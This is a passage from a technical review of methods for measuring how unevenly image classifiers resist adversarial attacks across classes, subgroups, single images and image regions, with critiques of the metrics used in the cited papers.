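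As with the fairness measures in the GF-Score, the choice of summary statistic affects which network looks more uneven. To measure inequality, Croce and colleagues divide the standard deviation of the classes' robust accuracies by their average, as does *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025). Croce and colleagues found that this ratio generally falls as networks become more robust. The ratio can fall even if the spread stays the same. Two of the networks that Tian and colleagues tested with projected gradient descent both had a standard deviation of 15 points, but the ratio was 0.29 for one and 0.25 for the other, which had the higher average.

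### Classes that attract errors

Robust accuracy by class finds weak source classes. Medi, Grabinski and Keuper (2024), in *Towards Class-wise Robustness Analysis*, proposed a measure for the target side, the class false positive score:

**score for a class = images of other classes that get its label / all misclassified images**

In the invented confusion matrix from the first section, the scores are 78/145 = 0.54 for dog, 57/145 = 0.39 for cat and 10/145 = 0.07 for automobile. The scores always add up to 1, so with ten classes an even spread would give each class 0.1. The formula counts images of other classes that receive a class's label, although Medi and colleagues sometimes describe a high score as a sign that the class's own images are easily misclassified.

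They applied the score to six kinds of adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10. On unaltered images, bird, deer and dog had the lowest accuracy, but the most common wrong labels were "airplane" and "cat". Under projected gradient descent with a budget of 8/255, deer had the fewest correct labels and "cat" was the most common wrong label. A list of robust accuracies would have shown only the weakness of deer. A separate targeted attack on a ResNet-50, with a smaller budget of 2/255, succeeded more often when the target was "cat" than when it was "deer". Deer is therefore the better source class for an attacker who wants an image to lose its correct label, while "cat" is the better target for one who wants to induce a false label.

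The score measures a share of the errors, so it doesn't show how many errors there are. One classifier could make ten errors and another 5,000, and "cat" could score 0.4 in both. A class's score can also go up just because the classifier has stopped making other kinds of mistake. A tester should report the number of false positives alongside the score.

Source and target weakness can also trade off against each other. If a developer adds a constant to the score for "cat", the classifier will label more images "cat". Real cats become harder to push out of their class, and images of other classes become easier to push into it. This might be part of the reason why deer was the weakest source class for Medi and colleagues while cat was the weakest for Benz and colleagues and for Tian and colleagues. (Cat was also the class that most often had the lowest GF-Score.)

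The formula for class-wise accuracy in the paper has a problem because it also counts true negatives, the images of other classes that correctly avoid the label:

**class-wise accuracy = (images of the class labelled correctly + images of other classes not given its label) / all images**

Suppose a test set has ten classes of equal size and a classifier never predicts "deer". It gets every deer image wrong, but it is correct not to label the other 90% of images "deer", so the class scores 0.9. The average over the ten classes cannot fall below 0.8, because each error lowers the scores of only two classes, the true one and the predicted one.

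Medi and colleagues probably didn't use this formula for their results. They compare each class with the network's overall accuracy, and the scales on their charts of robust accuracy run from 0.2 to 0.9, which is consistent with the usual measure, the share of each class's images that are labeled correctly. With the formula as printed, almost every class would look strong.

### When the attack is too weak

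Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to recheck 49 networks with published defences and found lower robust accuracy than originally reported in all but one. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for eight. One CIFAR-10 network had 89.48% robust accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, but 0% under the full AutoAttack suite.

Even well-tested networks have a measured robust accuracy a few points lower under a stronger attack. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), AutoAttack gave eleven ImageNet classifiers from RobustBench a robust accuracy 2.3 to 6.0 points lower than 100 steps of projected gradient descent did, with a budget of 4/255. One fell from 48.4% to 42.4%, below a network that it had beaten under the weaker attack. An attack with fewer steps can overstate robustness by much more. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates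 for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026), a vision transformer's score fell from 60.2% after ten attack steps to 8.2% after 200.

A weak attack can also flatter some classes more than others. Tian and colleagues noticed that projected gradient descent tends to stall when a network's confidences are nearly equal, and that this was most common for deer and cats. They changed the softmax temperature during the attack to make the confidences sharper. In the network with the flattest confidences, this lowered robust accuracy as follows:

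| Class | Original attack | With changed temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Bird | 41.0% | 33.3% |
| Cat | 34.5% | 17.6% |
| Deer | 47.9% | 23.0% |
| Dog | 51.5% | 41.6% |
| Horse | 70.5% | 66.9% |
| All ten classes | 60.7% | 50.4% |

Deer lost 25 points, while horse lost fewer than 4. Deer looked safer than bird under the original attack but scored 10 points lower than bird under the improved one.

The best precaution is to use several different attacks and count an image as vulnerable if any of them succeeds. RobustBench also excludes three kinds of classifier that tend to defeat standard attacks without being much more robust: those whose gradients are zero, those that behave randomly and those that run an optimisation for each prediction. It flags a result as unreliable if Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, lowers robust accuracy by over 0.2 percentage points more than the gradient-based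 attacks did. A tester can make the same comparison for each class. One network had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%, which AutoAttack lowered to 18.5%. Because Square Attack had caused such an extra drop, Croce and colleagues repeated it from 30 random starts, which lowered robust accuracy to 7.4%.

These precautions reduce the problem but don't remove it. An attack designed for a specific defence may still do better than AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein themselves call a minimal test.

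### Whether the order of classes holds

The ranking of classes has to be fairly stable across attacks to be useful, and in the table from Tian and colleagues it is. The ranking under projected gradient descent has a rank correlation of 0.99 with the ranking under the query attack, 0.98 with Carlini-Wagner, 0.89 with FGSM and 0.88 with the transfer attack.

Those figures are less impressive than they look. Under projected gradient descent, all six animals were weaker than all four vehicles, and a ranking that put animals below vehicles but was otherwise random would still have an average correlation of 0.73 with the projected gradient descent ranking. The finer order varies more between attacks. Deer was the second-weakest class under projected gradient descent and the query attack, but the fourth-weakest under FGSM and the transfer attack. The table supports calling cats the weakest class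 and the group of cats, deer, dogs and birds weak, but not an exact order within the group.

*Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) attacked ResNet-18 networks with 100 steps of projected gradient descent and found that cat and deer were the most vulnerable classes. The paper also compared how unevenly several training methods protected the classes. The same method was the most even under projected gradient descent, Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack. This suggests that different strong attacks give similar results about which networks protect classes more evenly, though two equally uneven networks can have different weak classes.

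The choice of budget matters mainly at the extremes. Robust accuracy is almost the same as clean accuracy when the budget is tiny, and close to zero for every class of an ordinary network when it is large, so that small differences in the attack determine how the classes rank. A comparison of models in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) had the problem of too large a budget. Switching to AutoAttack lowered average robustness from 0.20 to 0.04, and the new ranking of models had a correlation of only 0.64 with the original. A tester can avoid this by lowering the budget until accuracy differs clearly between classes, and by reporting results at several budgets.

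There is less evidence about different ways of measuring a change. Croce and colleagues found that robust accuracy for deer dropped sharply in networks tested with L-infinity attacks, but not in those tested with L2 attacks. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe the differences between classes as similar for both. The two groups of networks were also trained differently, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the measure. The closest recent evidence is about whole models. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* ranked 42 image models on a margin-based measure with L2 and L-infinity attacks, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.97. The order of the classes within each model could still differ between the two attacks.

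Studies of natural damage to pictures, such as blur, frost or electronic noise, give conflicting results. Benz and colleagues tested a ResNet-56 with 93.7% clean accuracy and found that cat was the weakest class under attack, but dog was the weakest under most kinds of natural damage. Medi and colleagues tested adversarially trained networks and found that classes with low clean accuracy stayed weak under natural damage, and that cat still attracted the most errors. The difference in training may explain the disagreement. Either way, blurred or noisy pictures are an unreliable substitute for an attack.

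A result from Benz and colleagues shows why the false positive score is also useful here. With random noise added to the images, the frog class had much higher accuracy than any other. But the network also labelled many noisy images of other classes as frogs, so the high accuracy was partly due to a bias towards that label.

### Computing time and number of images

AutoAttack requires a lot of computation. An image that resists every method goes through 19 gradient-based runs of 100 steps each, followed by 5,000 queries. On one data-centre processor, Croce and colleagues needed 15.1 hours to test a robust CIFAR-10 network. A less robust ImageNet network took 1.6 hours, partly because most of its images failed early and partly because they tested only 5,000. Grouping the results by class afterwards requires no further attacks.

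Attacking each image doesn't have to take longer when there are more classes. An untargeted version of FAB must calculate gradients for every class, which Croce and Hein consider prohibitive for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Limiting the attack to nine target classes keeps the computation per image constant. But it leaves out most of the possible wrong labels, so it can't rank all the target classes, which would take 999 targets per image.

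For source classes, an attack with far fewer steps may be enough. In their breakdown by class, Croce and colleagues used only Auto-PGD with three target classes and 20 steps for each, a total of 60 steps instead of 1,900. On average, the results differed from the full evaluation by less than 0.5 points. The error for a single class could be larger, so it makes sense to run the full suite on the classes that look weakest.

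The number of images per class is a harder limit. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, which gives cat's 25.3% a standard error of about 1.4 points. Tian and colleagues used only 200 images per class for their two slowest attacks. For one of the networks, the Carlini-Wagner attack left 38.5% of cats and 39.0% of birds correctly classified, a difference of one image. The RobustBench subset of ImageNet has about five images per class, and the 2026 comparison of PGD with AutoAttack used about one, both too few to give useful results for individual classes.

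Picking the worst class from many noisy results also makes it look worse than it is. Suppose 100 classes all have a true robust accuracy of 30%, and the tester has 100 images of each. By chance alone, the lowest measured accuracy will typically be between 18% and 19%. To handle classes with few images, *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* reports the average over the worst 10% of classes instead of only the worst class. This reduces the noise, but the average in this example would still be about 22%. The tester can correct for this by using half the images to choose the weak classes and the other half to measure them.

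### What public tools report

RobustBench is still the most widely used standard benchmark for adversarial robustness, according to *VanillaBench* (2026). Its leaderboard gives one clean accuracy and one robust accuracy for each network, with no breakdown by class. But many of the networks are free to download, so anyone with enough computing time can attack them again and group the results by class.

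The *Evaluation Metrics* page of HEART, a software library for testing image models against attacks, also recommends measuring how performance changes with the attacker's effort, such as the size of the change or the number of queries. Alongside robust accuracy, it defines "adversarial accuracy", which is 1 minus the attack success rate. It suggests the false positive rate as an additional metric but doesn't describe a breakdown by class, so testers have to group the results themselves.

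Subtracting adversarial accuracy from clean accuracy, one suggested sign of robustness, can mislead testers when adversarial accuracy is defined as 100% minus the attack success rate. A class with 50% clean accuracy and a 10% attack success rate has an adversarial accuracy of 90%, so the subtraction gives −40 points, which wrongly implies that the attack improved the classifier. If the success rate is measured on correctly classified images, the class's robust accuracy is 45%, and subtracting that from clean accuracy gives the actual loss of 5 points.

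## Weak groups and single images within a class

A class with average robust accuracy can contain a group of images that an attacker flips almost every time. In this invented example, a test set has 1,000 pictures of dogs, most of them on grass and the rest in snow:

| Group | Images | Correct before attack | Clean accuracy | Flipped by attack | Attack success rate | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
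| Dogs on grass | 800 | 720 | 90% | 216 | 30% | 63% |
| Dogs in snow | 200 | 180 | 90% | 162 | 90% | 9% |
| All dogs | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 378 | 42% | 52.2% |

If the network's robust accuracy over all classes is also about 52%, "dog" looks like an ordinary class. But an attacker who uses only the correctly classified pictures taken in snow succeeds nine times out of ten. The error rate on unattacked pictures doesn't reveal this weakness, because the classifier gets 90% of each group right.

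After an attack, a tester can always split a class into the images whose predicted label changed and those whose label didn't, so a gap between two groups means little by itself. A group is useful only if someone can recognise its members without attacking them, for example because the images show snow. A group can also be as small as a single image. An attacker who can use any picture of a dog needs only the weakest one, and a developer who wants a person to check risky pictures needs a score for each picture.

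Summary figures across single images can also hide the weak ones. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) compares 20 networks that turn tissue images into representations. It gives each image a margin that is negative when an irrelevant factor outweighs the biology. Virchow2 and CONCH have the same median margin, 0.20, but 12.9% of Virchow2's margins are zero or lower, compared with 22.5% of CONCH's. The worst tenth of images averages −0.11 for Virchow2 and −0.20 for CONCH. The paper doesn't test attacks, but a summary of distances to the decision boundary can hide the images closest to it in the same way.

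### Boundary distance and attack steps

In *Holistic Approach to Measure Sample-level Adversarial Vulnerability*, Nayak, Rawal and colleagues argue that boundary distance is not enough to describe how vulnerable an image is. They used DeepFool and projected gradient descent to attack a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images. Images that needed changes of similar L2 size took very different numbers of attack steps, and the correlation between size and steps was low. They explain this by suggesting that an attack can follow a curved path, so one image can take 5 steps and another 20 to end up equally far from where they started.

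Distance could still be the right measure despite this. An attacker with a fixed perturbation budget and unlimited computing time can succeed whenever the boundary lies within that budget, however many steps it takes. The number of steps matters mainly when the attacker has limited time or queries, and it also depends on the attack method and its step size. Some of the scatter could also come from attacks that missed the nearest boundary.

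Nayak and colleagues combine distance with a measure of how much the network relies on fine detail. They use the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, from low frequencies that describe gradual changes in brightness to high frequencies that describe textures and sharp edges. The method removes the highest frequencies band by band until the network's label changes. If the network keeps its label with the lowest ten bands but changes it with the lowest nine, the image has a flipping frequency of 10. A high flipping frequency means the label depends on fine detail, which is also what many attacks mainly alter.

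Their evidence for a link between fine detail and vulnerability compares two classes in an adversarially trained ResNet-18. In this test, they started with only the highest frequencies and added lower ones until the network gave its original label:

| Class | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Lowest band needed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least vulnerable | 92.5% | 64.8% | 1.06 |
| Most vulnerable | 48.3% | 16.4% | 9.44 |

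The weaker class needed much less of the low-frequency content. The paper calls the classes 1 and 3, which are automobile and cat in CIFAR-10's usual numbering. The attack success rates work out to 66% for the weaker class and 30% for the other, so the weaker class was easier to attack as well as harder to classify. With only two classes, the difference in fine detail could be linked to either problem, the vulnerability to attack or the difficulty of classification.

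### The combined trust score

The trust score T is the harmonic mean of two numbers:

**T = 2 × D × F / (D + F)**

D is the boundary distance, rescaled so that the nearest image in the dataset gets 0 and the farthest gets 1. F is the flipping frequency, rescaled in the same way and then reversed, so that the image most dependent on fine detail gets 0. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of the two numbers. An image with D = 0.5 and F = 0.5 scores 0.5, while one with D = 0.8 and F = 0.2 scores 0.32.

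The rescaling makes the scores hard to compare between datasets or networks. If distances run from 0 to 0.5, an image at 0.5 gets D = 1. Adding one image at distance 5 lowers the first image's D to 0.1, although its distance is still 0.5.

Nayak and colleagues use k-means, a standard clustering method, to divide images into a high-trust and a low-trust group, and a person checks the low-trust group. They report the share of flagged images that the classifier had labelled wrongly, which is the precision of the flagging:

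| Network | Attack used to estimate distance | Distance alone | Fine detail alone | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, adversarially trained | Projected gradient descent | 23.5% | 29.8% | 35.2% |
| ResNet-18, adversarially trained | DeepFool | 32.7% | 29.8% | 36.2% |
| ResNet-18 | Projected gradient descent | 8.6% | 11.7% | 12.4% |
| ResNet-18 | DeepFool | 11.5% | 11.7% | 13.9% |
| VGG-11 | Projected gradient descent | 10.2% | 14.3% | 17.6% |
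| VGG-11 | DeepFool | 12.2% | 14.3% | 14.6% |

The trust score had the highest precision in every row of the table, though sometimes by less than a percentage point, and 64–88% of the images it flagged already had the right label. The paper's text says the method flags "nearly 77%" of incorrect predictions on average, but the precision figures in the table average about 22%. The 77% may be recall, the share of all wrong labels that end up in the low-trust group. The paper has no recall figures to confirm this, although the project's website has separate headings for precision and recall.

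Another of their experiments shows why precision needs a baseline. They trained small networks on only 100 images per class and tested the flagging again. When the training images were chosen at random, the networks' labels were wrong 73–75% of the time, so flagging images at random would have had about that precision. The trust score did hardly better, with a precision of 75.8%.

Precision and recall here count ordinary mistakes, so neither shows whether low-trust images are easier to attack. The number of attack steps would be a more relevant test, but the paper compares steps only with distance, not with the trust score. Computing the score also requires attacking each image to estimate its distance, so the tester already knows how large a change was enough to alter the image's predicted class.

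### When margins can replace distance

Computing a margin takes one forward pass, much less computation than finding the boundary distance, so the margin would be a practical score for single images if it ranked them in the same order. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes the margin as a common measure for choosing images during adversarial training. But as noted earlier, the class scores may change faster for some images than for others, so the two rankings may differ.

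Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, tested how much this matters in practice. They call a network margin-consistent if, for any two images, the one closer to the decision boundary also has the smaller margin. They measure the margin from the predicted class instead of the true one, which makes no difference for images the network classifies correctly.

They prove that a network is margin-consistent exactly when, for every perturbation budget, some margin threshold separates the images an attacker can flip from the rest. To see why consistency is necessary, suppose one image has a boundary distance of 0.02 and a margin of 3, and another has a distance of 0.05 and a margin of 1. At a budget of 0.03, an attacker can flip only the first image, but any threshold high enough to flag it also flags the second.

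Real networks are only approximately consistent. To measure how consistent they are, Ngnawé and colleagues estimated each test image's distance to the boundary with a version of FAB that had no limit on the size of the change. They then calculated Kendall's rank correlation between distance and margin, which is the share of image pairs that have the same order on both measures minus the share that have opposite orders. A correlation of 0.75 means that 87.5% of pairs have the same order, and 0.28 means that 64% do.

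In the table, AUC is the probability that a vulnerable image has a smaller margin than a safe one. The last column shows how many safe images a tester would flag by setting the threshold to catch 95% of the vulnerable ones.

| Adversarially trained networks | Rank correlation | AUC | Safe images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity (17 networks) | 0.68–0.82 | 0.93–0.98 | 13–33% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, XU80 | 0.43 | 0.83 | 83% |
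| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, DI0 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 83% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity (13 networks) | 0.74–0.85 | 0.94–0.98 | 12–30% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 (10 networks) | 0.66–0.80 | 0.96–0.99 | 6–22% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity (5 networks) | 0.63–0.78 | 0.91–0.96 | 25–36% |

For most of these networks, the margin predicts well which images are vulnerable. The exceptions, XU80 and DI0, were both trained with methods designed to push the boundary away from individual images. This training may have weakened the link between margin and distance, but it can't be the whole explanation, because an L2 network from the same researchers as DI0 had a correlation of 0.66.

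Testers can't tell from robust accuracy which networks are exceptions. XU80 is one, even though its robust accuracy of 63.9% is the third highest of the CIFAR-10 networks tested with L-infinity attacks. A CIFAR-100 network with only 19.0% robust accuracy has a correlation of 0.83. Testers therefore have to attack a sample of images before trusting the margins for the rest.

A limit on how fast the scores can change doesn't guarantee consistency either. If the margin changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, images at distances of 0.5 and 1 from the boundary could still have margins of 0.4 and 0.3, so the farther image would have the smaller margin. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that consistency arises when the layers before the final one preserve distances up to a constant factor, at least in the directions that lead to the boundary. In support, they found that an image's distance from the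 boundary correlates with how far its representation has to move to cross the boundary, and that this second distance correlates with the margin.

For XU80 and DI0, a small extra network was trained to predict boundary distance from the representation, using 5,000 training images whose distances had been measured by attack. The rank correlation rose from 0.43 to 0.62 for XU80 and from 0.28 to 0.57 for DI0. At the threshold that catches 95% of vulnerable images, the share of safe images flagged fell to 33% for XU80 and 51% for DI0. The representations therefore contained information about distance that the margins did not capture.

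These results don't support using confidence scores for ordinary classifiers, because every network in the table was adversarially trained. Without that training, nearly every image may be close to the boundary. *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* (2026) likewise says that boundary distance has little interpretive value in networks that weren't adversarially trained.

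A margin threshold also offers little protection against an attacker who knows about it. The altered images in the experiments had margins much smaller than the thresholds, but they were made with FAB, which stops close to the boundary. Projected gradient descent can push an image well past the boundary.

### From single images to groups

With a score for each image, a tester can compare any groups, including demographic groups like those Nanda and colleagues studied. Ngnawé and colleagues compared the ten classes of CIFAR-10 this way. In a network with high consistency, classes that differed in distance also differed in margin, and distance and margin were strongly correlated within every class. In a network with low consistency, the correlation varied a lot between classes, so comparing their margins would have been misleading.

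Ngnawé and colleagues also use margins to estimate robust accuracy. They attack 500 images, find the margin threshold that best matches the attack results, and then count the correctly labelled images in the full test set whose margins are above it. The estimates were accurate for the consistent networks but not for XU80 and DI0. A tester could use the same method on a group, but would need to check the threshold on some of that group's images, because a threshold fitted to dogs on grass could be wrong for dogs in snow.

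These comparisons need a list of groups. If no one has recorded which images show dogs in snow, the tester has to find that group first.

### Finding groups without labels

Researchers call such a group a slice, and the search for groups with high error rates slice discovery. *Distributionally robust self-supervised learning for tabular data* (2024) defines an error slice as images of one class that share an attribute and have a much higher error rate than the class as a whole. A tester could look for groups that are easy to attack by replacing the error rate in this definition with the attack success rate.

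The Spotlight method of d'Eon and colleagues searches the classifier's own representation for neighbourhoods with many errors. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, instead use the representation from another network, such as CLIP, which places images and their descriptions in a shared space. Domino has three steps:

1. Convert every image into a point in the shared space.
2. Fit a statistical model in which each slice has its own region of the space, its own mix of true labels and its own mix of predicted labels. An adjustable weight sets how much the labels count compared with the images' positions.
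3. Compare the average position of each slice with a long list of phrases, and describe the slice with the phrase that fits best.

If a classifier labels many dogs in snow as wolves, those images should form a slice, because they are close together and share a true label (dog) and a predicted label (wolf). Step 3 might then describe the slice as "snow".

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested slice discovery on 1,235 combinations of a dataset, a classifier and a known weak slice. They created the slices by making a subgroup rare in the training data, correlating the label with another attribute, or adding wrong labels to a subgroup. Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, its top-ranked phrase was the slice's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of slice.

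The choice of representation made a large difference. For photographs and trained classifiers, Eyuboglu and colleagues measured how many of the ten images most strongly assigned to a slice belonged to it. This share was nearly 15 percentage points higher with CLIP than with the classifier's own representation. The gap was much smaller when the classifier relied on a correlated attribute, probably because its representation then contained that attribute. Slices that people can name score better in these tests, but an attacker may not need a name, so the classifier's own representation could still be useful for finding images that are easy to attack.

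*Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) groups images whose predictions depend on the training data in similar ways. This can also point to the training examples behind the errors, but a person still has to work out which feature caused the errors.

As with the worst class, the tester needs fresh images, not used in the search, to measure how weak a discovered slice is. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) cites evidence that classifiers often do well on the whole concept that a discovered slice seems to represent. For example, a method might find 20 misclassified dogs in snow even though the classifier gets most such dogs right. For the search itself, *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) recommends separate validation data, since a deep network may fit its training images almost perfectly.

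### Searching for attacks inside a cluster

*DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) also uses clusters, but to find regions where a network is safe from attack. It clusters inputs by their values, such as pixels, rather than by the network's representation of them. It first runs k-means with as many clusters as there are classes, then keeps splitting clusters with mixed labels until every cluster has a single label. It treats each cluster as a ball around its centre, whose radius is the average distance of the cluster's members from the centre.

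For each wrong label, a verification program called Reluplex then searches the ball for any point that scores higher for that label than for the right one. If it proves no such point exists, the region is safe against that label. If it finds one, that point is a possible adversarial example, which a person still has to check.

On MNIST digits, Gopinath and colleagues obtained 4,524 clusters with more than one image and tested the ten densest. Reluplex found counterexamples for every wrong label in eight of them, and for all but one in each of the other two. The test doesn't show which cluster is weakest, because a single counterexample doesn't show how many images an attacker could cause to be misclassified. The counterexample may also lie some distance from any real image.

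DeepSafe looked more successful on an aircraft collision-avoidance network with only five inputs, where Reluplex declared 18 of the 40 densest clusters safe. But Gopinath and colleagues built the clusters with L2 distance, which Reluplex couldn't handle, so they checked an L1 ball of the same radius at the center of each cluster (L1 distance adds up the absolute changes). In five dimensions, this ball fills only about 5% of the volume of the L2 ball, and they acknowledge that the guarantee covers only the part they checked.

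No published study appears to have attacked the images in slices found by methods such as Domino and compared their attack success rates with those of the rest of the class. DeepSafe comes closest, but it searched regions for counterexamples and didn't measure success rates. It is therefore unknown whether groups with many ordinary errors are also unusually easy to attack once those errors are excluded.

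A tester could investigate this by attacking the correctly labelled images and giving Domino the classifier's predictions after the attack instead of its original ones. Any slice Domino found would then be a group of images whose predictions are easy to flip, and the tester could check whether the weakness is real on fresh images.

### Two kinds of successful attack

Images can also be vulnerable for different reasons. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, distinguish two kinds of attack. One exploits patterns that help predict the class but are easy for an attacker to change, such as a faint texture common in pictures of cats. The other exploits an adversarial bug, their term for a blind spot in one trained network.

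To tell whether an attack has made a real change of class or exploited a bug in the network, researchers train four more copies of the network from different random starting points and average their outputs. They measure how much the attack changes this average, then divide by the typical difference between ordinary images of the two classes. A value near 1 means that the attack changes the other copies' outputs about as much as a real change of class would, while a value near 0 means that it has exploited a bug in the original network.

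The table shows results for ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10, where values below 0.10 count as bugs. Sharpness-aware minimization trains a network to be less sensitive to small changes in its weights.

| Training | L-infinity budget | Robust accuracy | Bugs among successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| Ordinary | 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| Ordinary | 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
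| Sharpness-aware | 1/255 | 79.1% | 27.8% |
| Sharpness-aware | 3/255 | 7.5% | 16.2% |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| Adversarial | 16/255 | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| Adversarial | 32/255 | 1.4% | 3.5% |

Bugs make up a large share of the successful attacks at small budgets, but nearly all successful attacks at larger budgets use fragile features. The bugs still exist, since a larger budget also allows every smaller change, but projected gradient descent tends to find fragile features when the budget allows them. The percentages therefore describe the attacks it found, and the same image may be vulnerable in both ways.

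Sharpness-aware training reduced the share of bugs but didn't make the fragile features harder to manipulate. Altering them took an average L2 change of 0.38 after either ordinary or sharpness-aware training, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training.

A single vulnerability score can be the same for two images that present different risks. Suppose both images are 0.3 from the boundary, one because of a bug and the other because of a fragile feature. Their margins could be the same too. An attacker with full access to the network can flip the prediction for either image. An attacker who has to work with a substitute network will probably succeed only on the image with the fragile feature, because other networks are likely to share that feature. It is therefore worth reporting both the smallest change that fools the deployed network and the smallest change that also fools retrained copies.

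Crawford and colleagues say that the two kinds of attack probably lie on a continuous spectrum, and that their measure may not work when retraining produces very different networks. They give no results by class or group, so it is unknown whether some groups are more exposed to bugs and others to fragile features.

Weaknesses specific to one network also limit what testers can learn from other networks. Raina and Gales (2023), in *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, trained detectors on several networks to predict which images an attacker could alter to change an unseen target network's prediction. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) notes that this approach misses images that are vulnerable only on the target network, so testers must test that network itself to find them.

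## Weak parts of an image

Most of the effect of an attack on a whole image can come from one part, such as a cat's face or a corner of the background. Knowing which part helps a developer check what the network relies on. It also matters for sticker attacks, which alter only a small area.

### Mapping the effect of an attack

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Analytics of Neuron Vulnerability to Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks*, start with an image that an attack has already flipped and measure how much each part of the attack contributes. They call the result a vulnerability map, and make it as follows:

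1. Run the classifier on the original image. Record its confidence in the true class and in the wrong class that the attack produced.
2. Copy a small square from the attacked image into the same place in the original.
3. Run the classifier on this mixed image. At the centre of the square, record how far confidence in the true class has fallen and how far confidence in the wrong class has risen.
4. Go back to the original image, move the square along by a fixed step, and repeat until the squares have covered the whole image.

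This gives two maps, one for the fall and one for the rise. The printed algorithm subtracts in the wrong order, so harmful squares would get negative numbers, but the comments beside it make the intention clear. Suppose the classifier's confidence for the original picture is 0.95 for "cat" and 0.04 for "dog". If copying a square around the face changes these to 0.60 and 0.38, the maps have values of 0.35 and 0.34 there. The software highlights the top 20% of pixels by default.

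In one CIFAR-10 picture of a cat that the attacked network labelled "dog", both maps highlighted the face, and the map for the fall in confidence in the true class also highlighted the feet. In a photograph of an operating room that the network labelled "clean room" after the attack, changes around the surgical gowns lowered confidence in the true class the most, while changes around the operating table and hands raised confidence in the wrong class the most. Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that the attack hid features around the table and exploited the gowns, but the maps suggest the reverse. Their evidence consists of case studies like these, which are easy to over-interpret, and feedback from two experts.

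Changing one square at a time can also miss parts that matter only in combination. Suppose there are two classes, the margin is 6, and the attack changes three squares, each of which lowers the margin by 3. Together the changes flip the predicted class, but each alone lowers confidence only from 0.998 to 0.953, so the map looks almost blank. Recording margins instead of confidences would show a drop of 3 for each square.

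Attacks may often work by accumulating support for a wrong label across parts of an image. Many networks compute features for each cell of a coarse grid and average them before the final layer. A tester can apply the final layer to each cell separately to see which label each part of the image supports. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) did this for an attack aimed at the label "sombrero". The attack succeeded by switching enough cells to outweigh those that still supported the right label.

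A vulnerability map also applies only to the attack that produced it. Li, Wang and colleagues used projected gradient descent with a budget of 8/255. A sticker changes a small area far more, so it might work best on a different part of the image.

### Important pixels and attacked pixels

Chattopadhyay, Yip and colleagues (2020), in *Spatially Correlated Patterns in Adversarial Images*, separate the pixels that matter for the correct label from those that matter for the attack. They find the important pixels with a class activation map, which projects the last layer's evidence for a label back onto the image. The attacked pixels are those that the attack changed by more than a chosen threshold. Combining the two gives four sets:

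| | Changed by the attack | Not changed by the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Important for the label | Useful and vulnerable | Useful only |
| Unimportant for the label | Vulnerable only | Neither |

They tested this on four two-class problems: two digits, two kinds of clothing, cats and dogs, and blood cells with and without malaria. For the first three, they compared the important and attacked areas using structural similarity, a measure that equals 1 for identical pictures. The similarity averaged 0.19 to 0.30 for single images and was below 0.1 for maps combined over a class. This suggests the two areas mostly differ, although structural similarity compares patterns of brightness and doesn't count shared pixels.

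A bigger problem is that Chattopadhyay and colleagues used FGSM, which normally changes every pixel value by the same amount, except where the result would go out of range or the gradient is exactly zero. The size of the change is therefore almost no guide to which pixels matter. Unless they used a variant that changes some pixels more than others, their "attacked" pixels may mainly be those that were not already black or white.

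They also tried blocking the "vulnerable only" area by giving all its pixels one fixed value, and then attacked the blocked images:

| Class | Clean accuracy, before and after blocking | Robust accuracy, before and after blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 98.97%, 85.35% | 3.47%, 3.49% |
| Dogs | 99.87%, 99.89% | 7.37%, 2.67% |
| Cells with malaria | 99.79%, 99.68% | 5.85%, 46.11% |
| Cells without malaria | 99.21%, 99.56% | 7.55%, 45.06% |

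Blocking helped a lot with the cells, but it did not make the cat class more robust, and it made the dog class easier to attack. One likely reason is that Chattopadhyay and colleagues blocked the same area in every image of a class, which they acknowledge makes sense only if the objects are always in the same position.

For digits and clothing, robust accuracy was above 90% even before blocking. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of 1/32, so each class may have had only 32 test images. The largest gain, from 90.62% to 100%, would then be a difference of three images.

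Even the result for malaria doesn't show that the blocked pixels were the weak ones. The attack could change them again after blocking, and a one-step attack may have worked poorly on the altered images. The paper doesn't test blocking an equally large area elsewhere, which would have been a useful control.

### One pixel and its neighbours

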